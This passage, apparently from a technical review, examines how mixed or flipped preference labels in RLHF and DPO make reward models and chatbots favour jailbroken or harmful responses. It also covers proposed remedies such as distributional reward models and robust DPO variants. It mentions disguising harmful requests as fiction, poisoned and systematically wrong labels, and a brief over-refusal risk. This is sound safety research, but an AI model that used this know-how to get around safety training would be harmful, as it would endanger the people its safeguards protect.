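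Anthropic's annotators recorded the strength of their preferences. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) report that they dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight.

If hidden context adds independent variation of the same kind to the value of every response, as ordinary lapses of attention might, the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value. Mixing helpfulness and harmlessness labels does not meet this condition, because annotators using the two criteria may agree about most responses but disagree sharply about a detailed answer to a harmful request.

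Because preference learning works like an election, annotators may also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Under a Borda count, voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last. In the example with 60% helpfulness labels, the refusal leads the harmful answer by 0.63 to 0.57. If a little over a third of the helpfulness raters falsely rank gibberish above the refusal, the refusal's score falls below the harmful answer's. Harmlessness raters cannot counter this in the same way, because they already rank the harmful answer last. This incentive is a known result in voting theory, but Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test whether real annotators act on it.

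Their analysis also covers other voting rules a developer could apply to the same frequencies, such as the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many other responses each one beats by a majority. This rule would not help in this example, because the harmful answer would win as soon as more than half of the labels were for helpfulness.

### Why the researchers relabelled HH-RLHF

Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained reward models on the original labels of HH-RLHF and found little of the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that they wanted to study. The dataset does not include the annotators' instructions, but the prompts in its helpfulness and harmlessness parts are so different that a prompt usually indicates which instructions applied. The models therefore scored responses to harmful prompts by harmlessness and responses to ordinary prompts by helpfulness.

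The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a randomly chosen half of the dataset using the opposite criterion. A harmful request could have a helpfulness label and an ordinary question could have a harmlessness label, so the prompt no longer indicated which criterion applied.

Swapping the criterion for a random half of the comparisons explains why the main text of the paper describes an even split between helpfulness and harmlessness labels, although 73% of the comparisons Bai and colleagues collected were about helpfulness (about 118,000, against 44,000 about harmlessness). Their first batch was nearly balanced, but later batches were almost entirely about helpfulness. The swap produces an even split whatever the original proportions. Here, half of the 73% kept their helpfulness labels and half of the other 27% gained them, for a total of 50%.

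The relabelling makes the experiment a cleaner test of the theory but a less direct test of HH-RLHF. It raised the share of helpfulness labels on deliberately harmful prompts from roughly zero to one half. It also introduced noise. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the original annotator, it agreed with the human label only 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own crowdworkers.

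The original data could still contribute to jailbreaks if an attacker disguises a harmful request as an ordinary task, such as writing fiction. A reward model that infers the criterion from the prompt might then score the responses for helpfulness instead of harmlessness. This would be a form of mismatched generalization, but it remains a conjecture because Siththaranjan and colleagues report jailbreak rates only for models trained on the relabelled data.

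### What the reward models preferred

The researchers trained reward models on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels or both, starting from Llama-2-7B, a small open language model. They made two passes over each separate set and one over the combined set, so that all the models had roughly the same amount of training.

The test used responses that Wei and colleagues had collected from ChatGPT and Claude for a study of jailbreaks. Siththaranjan and colleagues kept the prompts where one chatbot answered safely and the other complied, which left 187 pairs of responses. They defined the jailbreak rate as the share of these pairs in which the reward model scores the jailbroken response higher. They also measured helpfulness accuracy, the share of helpfulness test pairs from HH-RLHF in which the model scores the human annotator's preferred response higher.

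| Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness alone almost always preferred the safe response, but it was no better than chance at recognising helpful ones. Adding helpfulness labels mostly fixed this but raised the jailbreak rate to 25.1%. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on two competing objectives is a cause of jailbreaks.

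The combined model preferred jailbroken responses much more often than the model trained on harmlessness labels, but less than half as often as the one trained on helpfulness labels. Its jailbreak rate is slightly below 28%, the midpoint between the other two, so the results do not suggest that combining the labels makes a model more vulnerable than the average of the two separate models. To isolate the effect of hiding the criterion, the researchers would have needed another model trained on the same labels with the criterion recorded.

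In the three-response example, helpfulness raters always prefer the harmful answer, but the real helpfulness-only model preferred it in only 98 of 187 pairs (52%). Some jailbroken answers may have been poor, or the model may have had trouble judging them. The two responses in each pair also came from different chatbots, so differences in style as well as safety could have influenced the scores.

### Distributional preference learning

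Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, in which a reward model estimates a range of values for each response instead of a single number. A wide range suggests that people judging by different criteria would disagree about the response. The range represents disagreement in the labels, not a shortage of data, so it can stay wide even with unlimited labels.

In the simpler of its two versions, the model gives each response a mean $\hat\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $\hat\sigma(y)$, and treats the value of the response as a draw from the corresponding normal distribution. For a pair with chosen response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$, the loss is

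$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\hat\mu(y_w) - \hat\mu(y_l)}{\sqrt{\hat\sigma(y_w)^2 + \hat\sigma(y_l)^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so the expression inside the logarithm is the probability that a draw for the chosen response exceeds a draw for the rejected one. The second version, called categorical, learns a probability for each of ten evenly spaced values on a scale from 0 to 1. Its loss is also the negative logarithm of the probability that the chosen response's draw is higher, with ties counting as half.

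The example with 73% helpfulness labels shows why a spread is useful. The refusal always beats gibberish, which suggests a large gap between their rewards, but the harmful answer beats each of them equally often. A model that gives each response a single reward cannot reproduce this pattern. A distributional model can reproduce it almost exactly. For example, the harmful answer could have a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 10, while the refusal and gibberish have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.1.

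| Comparison | Share in the labels | Predicted with one reward each | Predicted with a mean and a spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer beats refusal | 73% | 58% | 73% |
| Harmful answer beats gibberish | 73% | 88% | 76% |
| Refusal beats gibberish | 100% | 85% | 100% |

The developer must then decide how to rank responses using these distributions. Ranking by the mean would put the harmful answer first, with 7 against 1. The researchers recommend a more cautious score, the 0.01 quantile, which a draw falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The refusal then scores 0.8, gibberish −0.2 and the harmful answer about −16, which is the order harmlessness raters gave.

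On the 187 test pairs, the cautious score made a large difference.

| Reward model trained on combined labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Without the cautious score, both versions preferred jailbroken responses more often than the standard model did. The three-response example may explain why. When 60% of the labels are for helpfulness, the Borda count ranks the refusal first, but a distributional model that fits the labels must give the harmful answer a higher mean than the refusal, because the harmful answer wins most direct comparisons between the two. Modelling disagreement can therefore make a reward model less safe if the developer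 ignores the spread when ranking responses.

At its best result, 13.4%, the categorical model preferred 25 jailbroken responses, compared with 47 for the standard model. The other version, at 20.3%, preferred only nine fewer than the standard model, which could be due to chance. Helpfulness accuracy fell by about two percentage points in both cases. It was measured mostly on ordinary requests, so it does not show whether the cautious score would cause over-refusal. That is a real risk, because the score penalises any response on which annotators disagree, whatever the reason.

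The distributions can also reveal hidden context in a dataset. Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt $r^2$, a statistic that measures how much of the variation in an outcome the known information explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(y)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\hat\mu(y)] + \mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma(y)^2]}.$$

A number near 1 means that the text of the prompt and response accounts for nearly all the variation in value, and a lower number means that hidden context accounts for more of it.

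| Training labels | $r^2$, mean and variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions correctly gave the lowest value to the combined data, without any information about the criteria. But a value of 0.53 came from mixed criteria in one version and a single criterion in the other, so a developer needs a comparable dataset with known criteria to interpret it. The developer also cannot tell the cause from a low value alone, since annotators with different values could produce the same effect. In *Preference Learning in Alignment*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, a member of the team described detecting hidden context as the main use of the method. That seems fair, because detection worked in both versions, while only one clearly improved resistance to jailbreaks.

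### Keeping several reward models

In *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) tried to represent the conflicting criteria with separate reward models. Their method treats every preference pair as a test that a reward model passes if it ranks the two responses as labelled. A model is Pareto-optimal if no other model passes all the same tests and at least one more. If the labels contain no errors, the best model for each group of like-minded annotators is Pareto-optimal. A search for such models should therefore find one for helpfulness raters and one for harmlessness raters, even if the data doesn't record who belongs to which group.

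The search starts with 1,000 random candidates. Lexicase selection puts the preference pairs in random order and goes through them one by one, removing the candidates that fail on each pair. If all the remaining candidates fail, it skips that pair. When one candidate is left, the procedure saves a copy, reshuffles the pairs and starts again with all 1,000 candidates. An order that begins with helpfulness labels tends to select a model that favours helpfulness, and a different order may select one that favours harmlessness. Once 1,000 copies are saved, the method makes small random changes to them and repeats the process, for 100 rounds in total.

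The researchers then drew 100 models from the final set and scored each response by either the average of the models' scores or their 10th percentile, a cautious measure similar to the 0.01 quantile. The average gave a jailbreak rate of 17.6% and helpfulness accuracy of 66.1%, while the 10th percentile gave 15.0% and 65.7%. Unlike distributional preference learning, the method beat the standard model even with the average score.

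For comparison, the paper also tested an older method that draws many reward models from a probability distribution based on the Bradley-Terry model. Switching from the average score to the cautious one barely changed this method's jailbreak rate (28.3% to 27.8%) but cut its helpfulness accuracy from 67.5% to 50.4%. A cautious score seems to help only if the set of reward models includes ones that represent the conflicting criteria.

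These results support the idea that mixed criteria were part of the problem, but they are not an independent replication. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues started from the reward model that Siththaranjan's team had trained and changed only its last layer. They also used the same kind of jailbreak test and reused the earlier figures for the standard and distributional models. The difference between their 15.0% and the best earlier result of 13.4% would be three responses out of 187. The theory also assumes that the labels contain no errors, but the labels in this dataset clearly do.

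### From reward models to chatbots

All these jailbreak rates measure how often a reward model prefers the jailbroken response out of two existing responses. They are not attack success rates, because nobody attacked a chatbot trained with these reward models. Siththaranjan and colleagues expect that a chatbot trained with a reward model that favours a jailbroken response would learn to give that response. This is plausible, but several steps in RLHF could change the outcome. The chatbot writes its own responses, which may be unlike those from ChatGPT and Claude, and it is penalised for moving away from its starting point, which limits how far it follows the reward. Training could also make the cautious score less effective, because the chatbot might learn to write harmful answers for which the reward model underestimates the disagreement.

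Bai and colleagues did train chatbots, with up to 52 billion parameters, on the original human labels. Crowdworkers found it far easier to provoke harmful responses from chatbots trained only on helpfulness than from those trained on both criteria. The reward models in the later experiment showed the same difference between helpfulness-only and combined labels. But the crowdworkers did not use a standard set of jailbreaks, and the comparison does not show whether a chatbot would resist better if its training data recorded which criterion each label was based on.

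The original mixture also worked better than one might expect from the voting argument. Reward models that Bai and colleagues trained on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other, while models trained on both learned to reward polite refusals of harmful requests as well as helpful answers to ordinary ones. Larger models were much less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. However, the combined reward models were slightly underconfident about which response people would prefer, whereas models trained only on helpfulness gave accurate probabilities.

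*Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, tests this more directly. The researchers had a chatbot repeatedly revise its responses to provocative prompts to make them less harmful, then scored each version with three 52-billion-parameter reward models. With each revision, the scores from the harmlessness model and the combined model rose, while those from the helpfulness model fell. A large reward model trained on the original mixture can therefore judge responses to openly harmful prompts by their harmlessness. This agrees with what Siththaranjan and colleagues saw before they relabelled the data, but the experiment did not test disguised requests.

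There appears to be no published replication of the 2023 jailbreak result on trained chatbots.

### Datasets that disagree about refusing

In HH-RLHF, the prompt usually shows whether annotators were judging helpfulness or harmlessness. But developers often combine several datasets, whose annotators may judge the same kind of harmful request in opposite ways. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, compared seven datasets to find such disagreements. For each dataset, they trained a small neural network to pick out recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, such as whether one refuses. They then had an AI model describe these differences in words, and estimated how each one affected a response's chance of being chosen, after accounting for length.

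In HH-RLHF, engaging with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing reduced a response's chance of being chosen by 14 percentage points. In data from LMArena, a website where the public compares chatbots, refusing reduced a response's chance by 31 points, the largest effect in that dataset. Many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests, and voters usually preferred the unsafe alternative. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) analysed similar data and found a weaker pattern, in which voters did not noticeably favour less harmful responses.

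Movva and colleagues warn that combining datasets with conflicting preferences could cancel out their effects or affect a chatbot in unexpected ways. A mixture of LMArena and HH-RLHF would include harmful requests with labels favouring compliance and similar ones with labels favouring refusal. Siththaranjan and colleagues created such a conflict by relabelling half a dataset, but in this mixture it would come from real human choices.

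Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on LMArena data alone, rather than on a mixture, and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models on which random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it had learned to prefer unsafe responses. When they swapped the labels on the 1,000 pairs in which voters' dislike of refusals was most relevant, the score rose to 46.2%, with no measurable loss on other subjects. This result, too, is about a reward model, but they connect it to a 2024 finding by Ivison and colleagues that RLHF with LMArena data made language models less safe.

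## What do randomly flipped labels do to a model's safety?

Random flips weaken a model's preference for refusing, but they don't reverse it as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. In experiments, the win rates of chatbots trained with DPO fell as researchers flipped more labels, and fell faster as the flip rate approached 50%. Nearly all of this evidence is about win rates, and none of the experiments described here tested models trained at different flip rates against jailbreaks.

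### How flips shrink the reward gap

Labels made under conflicting criteria can all be correct. A flipped label is wrong by the annotator's own standard. Suppose that careful annotators would choose the refusal over the harmful answer with probability $p$, and that the flip rate is $\varepsilon$. A recorded label favours the refusal if an annotator chose it and the label survived, or if an annotator chose the harmful answer and a flip reversed the label. The share of labels that favour the refusal is therefore

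$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p) = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2\varepsilon)\big(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big).$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap that fits these labels is their log-odds, $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. The table extends the earlier example, in which $p$ is 95%, to a range of flip rates.

| Flip rate | Labels favouring the refusal | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 86% | 1.82 |
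| 20% | 77% | 1.21 |
| 30% | 68% | 0.75 |
| 40% | 59% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |

Random flips at rate $\varepsilon$ pull the share towards one half by the factor $1-2\varepsilon$, so it stays above one half at any flip rate below 50%. But a flip rate of 10% already removes more than a third of the gap.

When a dataset has few comparisons of similar responses, random flips can leave most of the labels favouring the harmful answer. With only 25 comparable pairs for some unusual kind of request, the probability of this is about 0.15% at a flip rate of 20%, but 18% at 40%. More data of the same kind solves this problem. Im and Li, in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse training that stops after a limited number of steps, as it does in practice. They also find that the damage from noise depends on the number of samples and on how the preference data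 are distributed.

### When most annotators miss the same harm

Real labelling mistakes are more common on some prompts than on others. Suppose some prompts disguise a harmful request as fiction, and three quarters of annotators miss the harm and choose the wrong response, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.75 for these prompts. The formula then gives 27.5% of labels favouring the refusal and a reward gap of −0.97, so the harmful answer gets the higher reward. Collecting ten times as many labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of this wrong gap more precise.

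These errors would barely raise the overall flip rate, adding 1.5 percentage points if such prompts make up 2% of the dataset. A model trained on a dataset with 20% random flips can thus learn to rank responses correctly for every kind of prompt, while a model trained on one with 1.5% errors, all on the kind of prompt an attacker would use, learns the wrong ranking for those prompts. Published audits mostly report overall rates, which do not distinguish these cases.

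A preference that most annotators share has the same effect. Movva and colleagues found that LMArena voters tend to prefer unsafe answers to refusals. A developer who wants refusals would have to treat those votes as systematic errors.

Theoretical work often assumes that the noise rate, the probability that a label is wrong, is below one half. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) makes this assumption, though it attributes wrong labels to both cognitive errors and social biases. The assumption is reasonable for slips of attention, but a bias that most annotators share could push the rate above one half on the prompts it affects.

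### Measured losses of win rate

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) made an early systematic measurement in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and continuing conversations from HH-RLHF. They say they used only the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, but the 161,000 training items they report match the size of the whole dataset, so they may have included some harmlessness data.

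The researchers treated the rankings of an 11-billion-parameter reward model as correct, so they knew which labels were wrong. They had a 770-million-parameter language model write eight responses to each prompt and grouped these into four pairs. They ranked each pair with the reward model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the rankings, and trained the language model on the result with DPO. They then measured how often the reward model preferred the language model's responses after DPO to its responses before.

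Each ten-point increase in label noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the model at 45% noise and made it worse only when the labels were completely random. This is probably because the model can still learn the correct ranking under moderate noise, but close to 50% the remaining signal is too weak to learn from a limited dataset. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) cite the 30-point loss in *When Human Preferences Flip* without mentioning that it occurred only at high noise rates.

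Gao and colleagues compared three kinds of noise. One flipped every label with the same probability, one made flips more likely when the two responses were close in quality, and one added random errors to the reward model's scores. All three did similar damage at equal noise rates. But in all three, each pair was still more likely to be labelled correctly than incorrectly, so the result does not extend to pairs that most annotators would mislabel. Gao and colleagues also tested two standard precautions against learning from noise. A larger $\beta$, which keeps the chatbot closer to its starting point, generally did not help, and dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, did harm at higher rates.

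*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) reports a newer experiment that compared models trained on flipped labels with a model trained by DPO on the original ones. The researchers used a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset. A reward model judged the responses to 2,000 prompts. Models trained with plain DPO had a win rate of 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%, where 50% would mean no loss. Each additional 10% of flips lowered the win rate by between four and seven points, in line with the earlier finding for noise below 30%. The prompts were general, and the researchers did not test safety.

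Xu and colleagues calculated a score for each pair from features such as response length and flipped the pairs whose score exceeded a threshold, so the errors were concentrated in particular kinds of pairs. On HH_Golden, a variant of HH-RLHF with large differences between chosen and rejected responses, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate against the starting model from 87.0% to 34.1%. DPO had made the model worse, which happened in Gao and colleagues' experiment only when the labels were completely random. Concentrated errors may therefore do much more damage than scattered ones.

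The comparison is rough, however, because the models, data and judges differed. The effect also did not recur on UltraFeedback, where DPO's win rate fell from 67.0% to 56.4% with 20% of labels flipped but was back at 64.4% with 40% flipped. Over the same range, its accuracy at ranking correctly labelled test pairs fell from 68% to 52%, barely better than chance. On HH_Golden with 10% flipped, the model still ranked 93.5% of pairs correctly, but its own responses usually lost. Ranking accuracy and win rate can therefore diverge, and neither measures how often a chatbot gives harmful answers.

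### Correcting for a known flip rate

Several methods change the loss to allow for wrong labels. Write $\ell(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair, and $\ell(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss with the two labels swapped. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, is a form of label smoothing. It treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w).$$

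Ordinary DPO can keep widening the gap in implied reward between the chosen and rejected responses in a single pair without limit. cDPO stops widening it when the chatbot's implied probability of preferring the chosen response reaches $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, this happens at a gap of 1.39. This limits how strongly the chatbot can memorise a wrong label.

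But smoothing shrinks the gap further instead of undoing the flips. In the example with 77% of labels favouring the refusal, the flips reduced the gap from 2.94 to 1.21, and cDPO reduces it to 0.67 by fitting a share of $0.8 \times 0.77 + 0.2 \times 0.23 = 66\%$.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that cDPO's loss is biased and propose a correction, robust DPO (rDPO), that subtracts the swapped loss instead of adding it:

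$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

To see why this works, let $A$ be the DPO loss with the correct label and $B$ the loss with the wrong one. A fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of labels is correct and contributes $(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B$, while a fraction $\varepsilon$ is wrong and contributes $(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A$. In the average, the $B$ terms cancel:

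$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big[(1-\varepsilon)A - \varepsilon B\big] + \varepsilon\big[(1-\varepsilon)B - \varepsilon A\big]}{1-2\varepsilon} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2 - \varepsilon^2}{1-2\varepsilon}\,A = A.$$

On average, then, the loss is the one that correct labels would have given. With enough data, rDPO recovers the original gap of 2.94.

rDPO's correction makes the loss vary more from pair to pair. Suppose the chatbot favours the refusal by a gap of 3 and the flip rate is 20%. The DPO loss is 0.05 for a correct label and 3.05 for a swapped one. Under rDPO, the losses are −0.95 and 4.05, and their average, weighted by the flip rate, is 0.05, the same as the DPO loss for a correct label. Chowdhury and colleagues prove, for a simplified class of models, that the bound on the trained model's error grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate, and shrinks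 with the square root of the number of pairs. To keep the same bound as with no flips, a developer would need 2.8 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

Both methods require a value for the flip rate, which is assumed to be the same for every pair. For rDPO, it must be below one half. The theory of rDPO treats the rate as known, but in practice Chowdhury and colleagues tune it by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that works best on held-out data. Overestimating the rate makes rDPO less accurate. In a simulation by Luo and colleagues without any flips, rDPO's error in recovering the true preferences was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO.

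In their experiment with a language model, Luo and colleagues gave both methods the true flip rate, which a developer with real data would not know. The results below are again win rates against DPO with the original labels.

| Method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| cDPO | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| rDPO | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |

cDPO did worse than making no correction, as one would expect if it shrinks an already reduced gap. rDPO recovered part of the loss, but even with the right flip rate it fell ten points short at 30% flips. Other conditions can favour smoothing. On HH_Golden, Xu and colleagues found that cDPO had a higher win rate than DPO at every flip rate they tested, including 57.0% against 34.1% with 10% flips.

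### Estimating which pairs are flipped

A single flip rate cannot describe errors that cluster on certain prompts. Flipping-aware DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, gives each pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon_i$. If $p_i$ is the chatbot's implied probability that the response marked as chosen is really the better one, the loss is

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,p_i + \varepsilon_i\,(1-p_i)\big].$$

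The expression in brackets applies the earlier formula for flipped labels to one pair. A logistic regression estimates $\varepsilon_i$ from the lengths of the two responses, how predictable their text is to the chatbot, and the rewards implied by the chatbot's probabilities. Training first fits this regression while the chatbot has learned only general patterns, then alternates between updating the regression and the chatbot. A pair has no effect at $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$, and above 0.5 it counts as evidence for the opposite label.

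The losses give different weights to a suspicious label. In this example, the training data contains five copies of a pair for which every careful annotator would choose the refusal, but one of the five labels is swapped. The chatbot already favours the refusal by a gap of 3, and each method uses a flip rate of 20%. A positive weight moves the chatbot towards the response marked as chosen, and a negative weight moves it away.

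| Loss | Weight of a correct label | Weight of the swapped label | Average push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| cDPO | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| rDPO | 0.38 | 1.29 | 0.05 |
| Flipping-aware DPO | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.004 |

With DPO, the one flipped label outweighs the four correct ones, so the chatbot becomes less likely to refuse. rDPO raises the weight of all five labels enough that the correct ones narrowly outweigh the flipped one. Flipping-aware DPO gives the flipped label almost no weight because it strongly contradicts the chatbot's own preferences.

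On HH_Golden, this method kept its win rate between 78.6% and 88.9% at flip rates from 10% to 40%, while DPO never exceeded 34.1%. However, the test suited the method because the researchers generated the flips from a logistic model of the pairs' features, the same type of model that the method fits, although they let the method use only length. A developer has to choose features that predict real annotators' errors, and the guarantee holds only if the resulting flip probabilities are accurate. The method also needs a chatbot whose early preferences are roughly right. At 20% flips, win rates were 53% to 77% without the initial fitting stage and 70% to 83% with it.

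Luo and colleagues' reliability-weighted DPO gives each pair a weight $w_i$, equal to $1-\varepsilon_i$ in the formula above, without using predictive features. It penalises departures from 1 so that most pairs keep their full weight. The method first trains the chatbot with ordinary DPO, then lowers the weight of pairs whose labels strongly contradict the trained chatbot, trains again and repeats. The developer doesn't need to know the flip rate but has to set a threshold for strong disagreement, and the first round of DPO has to learn roughly the right preferences.

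Its win rates against DPO on the original labels were 53.4%, 53.7% and 55.1% with 10%, 20% and 30% flips. Detecting flips can explain only part of this. The method flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11% to 13% of the correct ones, so at most half of its flags were right. It also beat DPO when nobody had flipped any labels, with a win rate of 52.8%. PLC-DPO, a rival method from Cho and colleagues, did equally well, although its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Some of the benefit may come from training less hard on pairs that the chatbot finds difficult, whether or not their labels are wrong. *RE-PO*, which also estimates the probability that each label is correct and reweights the pairs, reports gains in win rate too.

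There is a limit to what any such method can detect. Luo and colleagues prove that if a flipped and an unflipped label are equally likely beforehand, and each pair has one label, the lowest possible error rate in telling them apart is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}},$$

where $d$ is the true reward gap between the two responses. This holds even for someone who knows $d$ exactly. For a gap of 3 the error rate is 5%, but for a gap of 0.5 it is 38%. Flips are therefore hardest to find in borderline cases, where a dataset is supposed to teach the chatbot where to draw the line.

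Systematic errors are a worse problem. If most annotators miss a disguised harm, the first round of DPO trains the chatbot to prefer the harmful answer, and the few correct labels then contradict the chatbot's preferences. A method that relies on those early preferences would give the correct labels less weight. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that flips tied to a feature of the data can mislead the first round even when they are a minority. In their simulations of such flips, the angle between the learned and the true preferences was 0.591 with DPO and 0.566 with their method, the best of those tested.

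### Harmful answers and jailbreaks

In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) flipped up to 40% of the labels in a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with about 30,000 pairs, then trained two models of around 3 billion parameters. DPO's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini, dropped markedly as the flip rate rose, and methods designed for noisy labels also declined under heavy noise. The researchers treat this win rate as a measure of safety, but they did not report how often the models trained on flipped data gave harmful answers.

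Flips in this dataset may also be milder than the flip rates suggest. In the larger PKU-SafeRLHF sample that Kumar and colleagues classified, only 16% of pairs had a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, while in 82% both responses were unsafe. If the smaller version is similar, most random flips would reverse the ranking of two unsafe responses, and only about one in six would teach the model to prefer an unsafe response to a safe one.

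Yang and colleagues propose ShaPO, a method meant to keep small changes to a model's parameters from undoing its safety training. ShaPO finds the 1% of neurons most closely related to the difference between safe and unsafe responses, shifts them in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model to do well despite that shift. One version, ShaPO-R, had the highest win rate at every flip rate. But ShaPO-R takes its training targets from a separate reward model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, and its loss, as written in the paper, stays the same when the chosen and rejected responses are swapped. Its success with flipped labels therefore shows the value of a second, uncorrupted source of judgements.

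CompassDPO, first called wDPO, comes from an overlapping team and needs no outside reward model. During training, it checks each pair against the preferences the chatbot has formed so far. After a delay, it mixes in some of the loss calculated with the labels swapped for a limited number of conflicting pairs. It also caps the influence of pairs with very high losses. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested it in *CompassDPO* on PKU-SafeRLHF with four base models and on several other safety benchmarks, and report that it was more robust than DPO and its variants, especially with flipped labels. Its published scores include a harmful-answer rate of 21.5% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, but without the flip rate or the base model, we can't tell from them how much flips affect safety.

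Yang and colleagues did count harmful answers from models trained on unflipped labels. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that each model answered harmfully, according to one of the study's two AI judges.

| Base model | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 65.0% | 76.0% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.0% | 65.5% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.0% | 61.0% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.5% | 45.5% | 3.0% |

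The researchers had not flipped any labels, so these large differences do not measure tolerance of added noise. They may instead come from the weights. cDPO stops widening the gap between the preferred and rejected responses early, while rDPO keeps widening it however well the chatbot already ranks the pair. Training with rDPO may therefore make a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, but the researchers did not report over-refusal in this comparison.

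They call these figures attack success rates, but their description of the tests mentions no jailbreak method. The HarmBench results are all multiples of 0.5%, which fits the benchmark's standard list of 200 plainly worded requests. By the definitions used in jailbreak testing, the figures measure how often the models gave harmful answers to plain requests, not how often jailbreaks succeeded.

Such tests could miss the damage that flips do to jailbreak resistance. At a flip rate of 40%, the remaining reward gap is 0.36. By the formula for the best chatbot, with $\beta$ at 0.1, this gap divides the odds of a harmful answer by about 38. If the starting model is equally likely to comply with a plain request or refuse it, the trained chatbot favours refusing by 38 to 1 and looks fairly safe. If a disguise makes the starting model 1,000 times as likely to comply as to refuse, and the same gap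 applies, the trained chatbot still favours complying by 26 to 1. At a flip rate of 20%, the gap is 1.21, which divides the odds by about 177,000, enough to make the chatbot refuse both requests. In this idealised example, which no experiment described here has tested, random flips make the chatbot vulnerable to jailbreaks before they visibly change its answers to plain requests.

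## Can correctly labelled pairs still leave a model easy to jailbreak?

Correctly labelled pairs can still leave a model easy to jailbreak. A pair that ranks a refusal above a harmful answer can teach the model little about harm, because the two responses may also differ in something easier to learn, such as style. Resistance also depends on which pairs are selected. In one experiment, training on 5,406 selected pairs made a small model far more resistant to a jailbreak than training on the full set of 63,094 pairs they came from. The evidence about style is weaker, because most of it comes from tests that use harmful requests without a jailbreak or that do not measure safety.

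### Pairs from one model or several

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared sets of 10,000 preference pairs that used the same PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and differed only in where the responses came from. They used six open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first trained each model to imitate 50,000 general responses and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then applied DPO with one of the sets of pairs.

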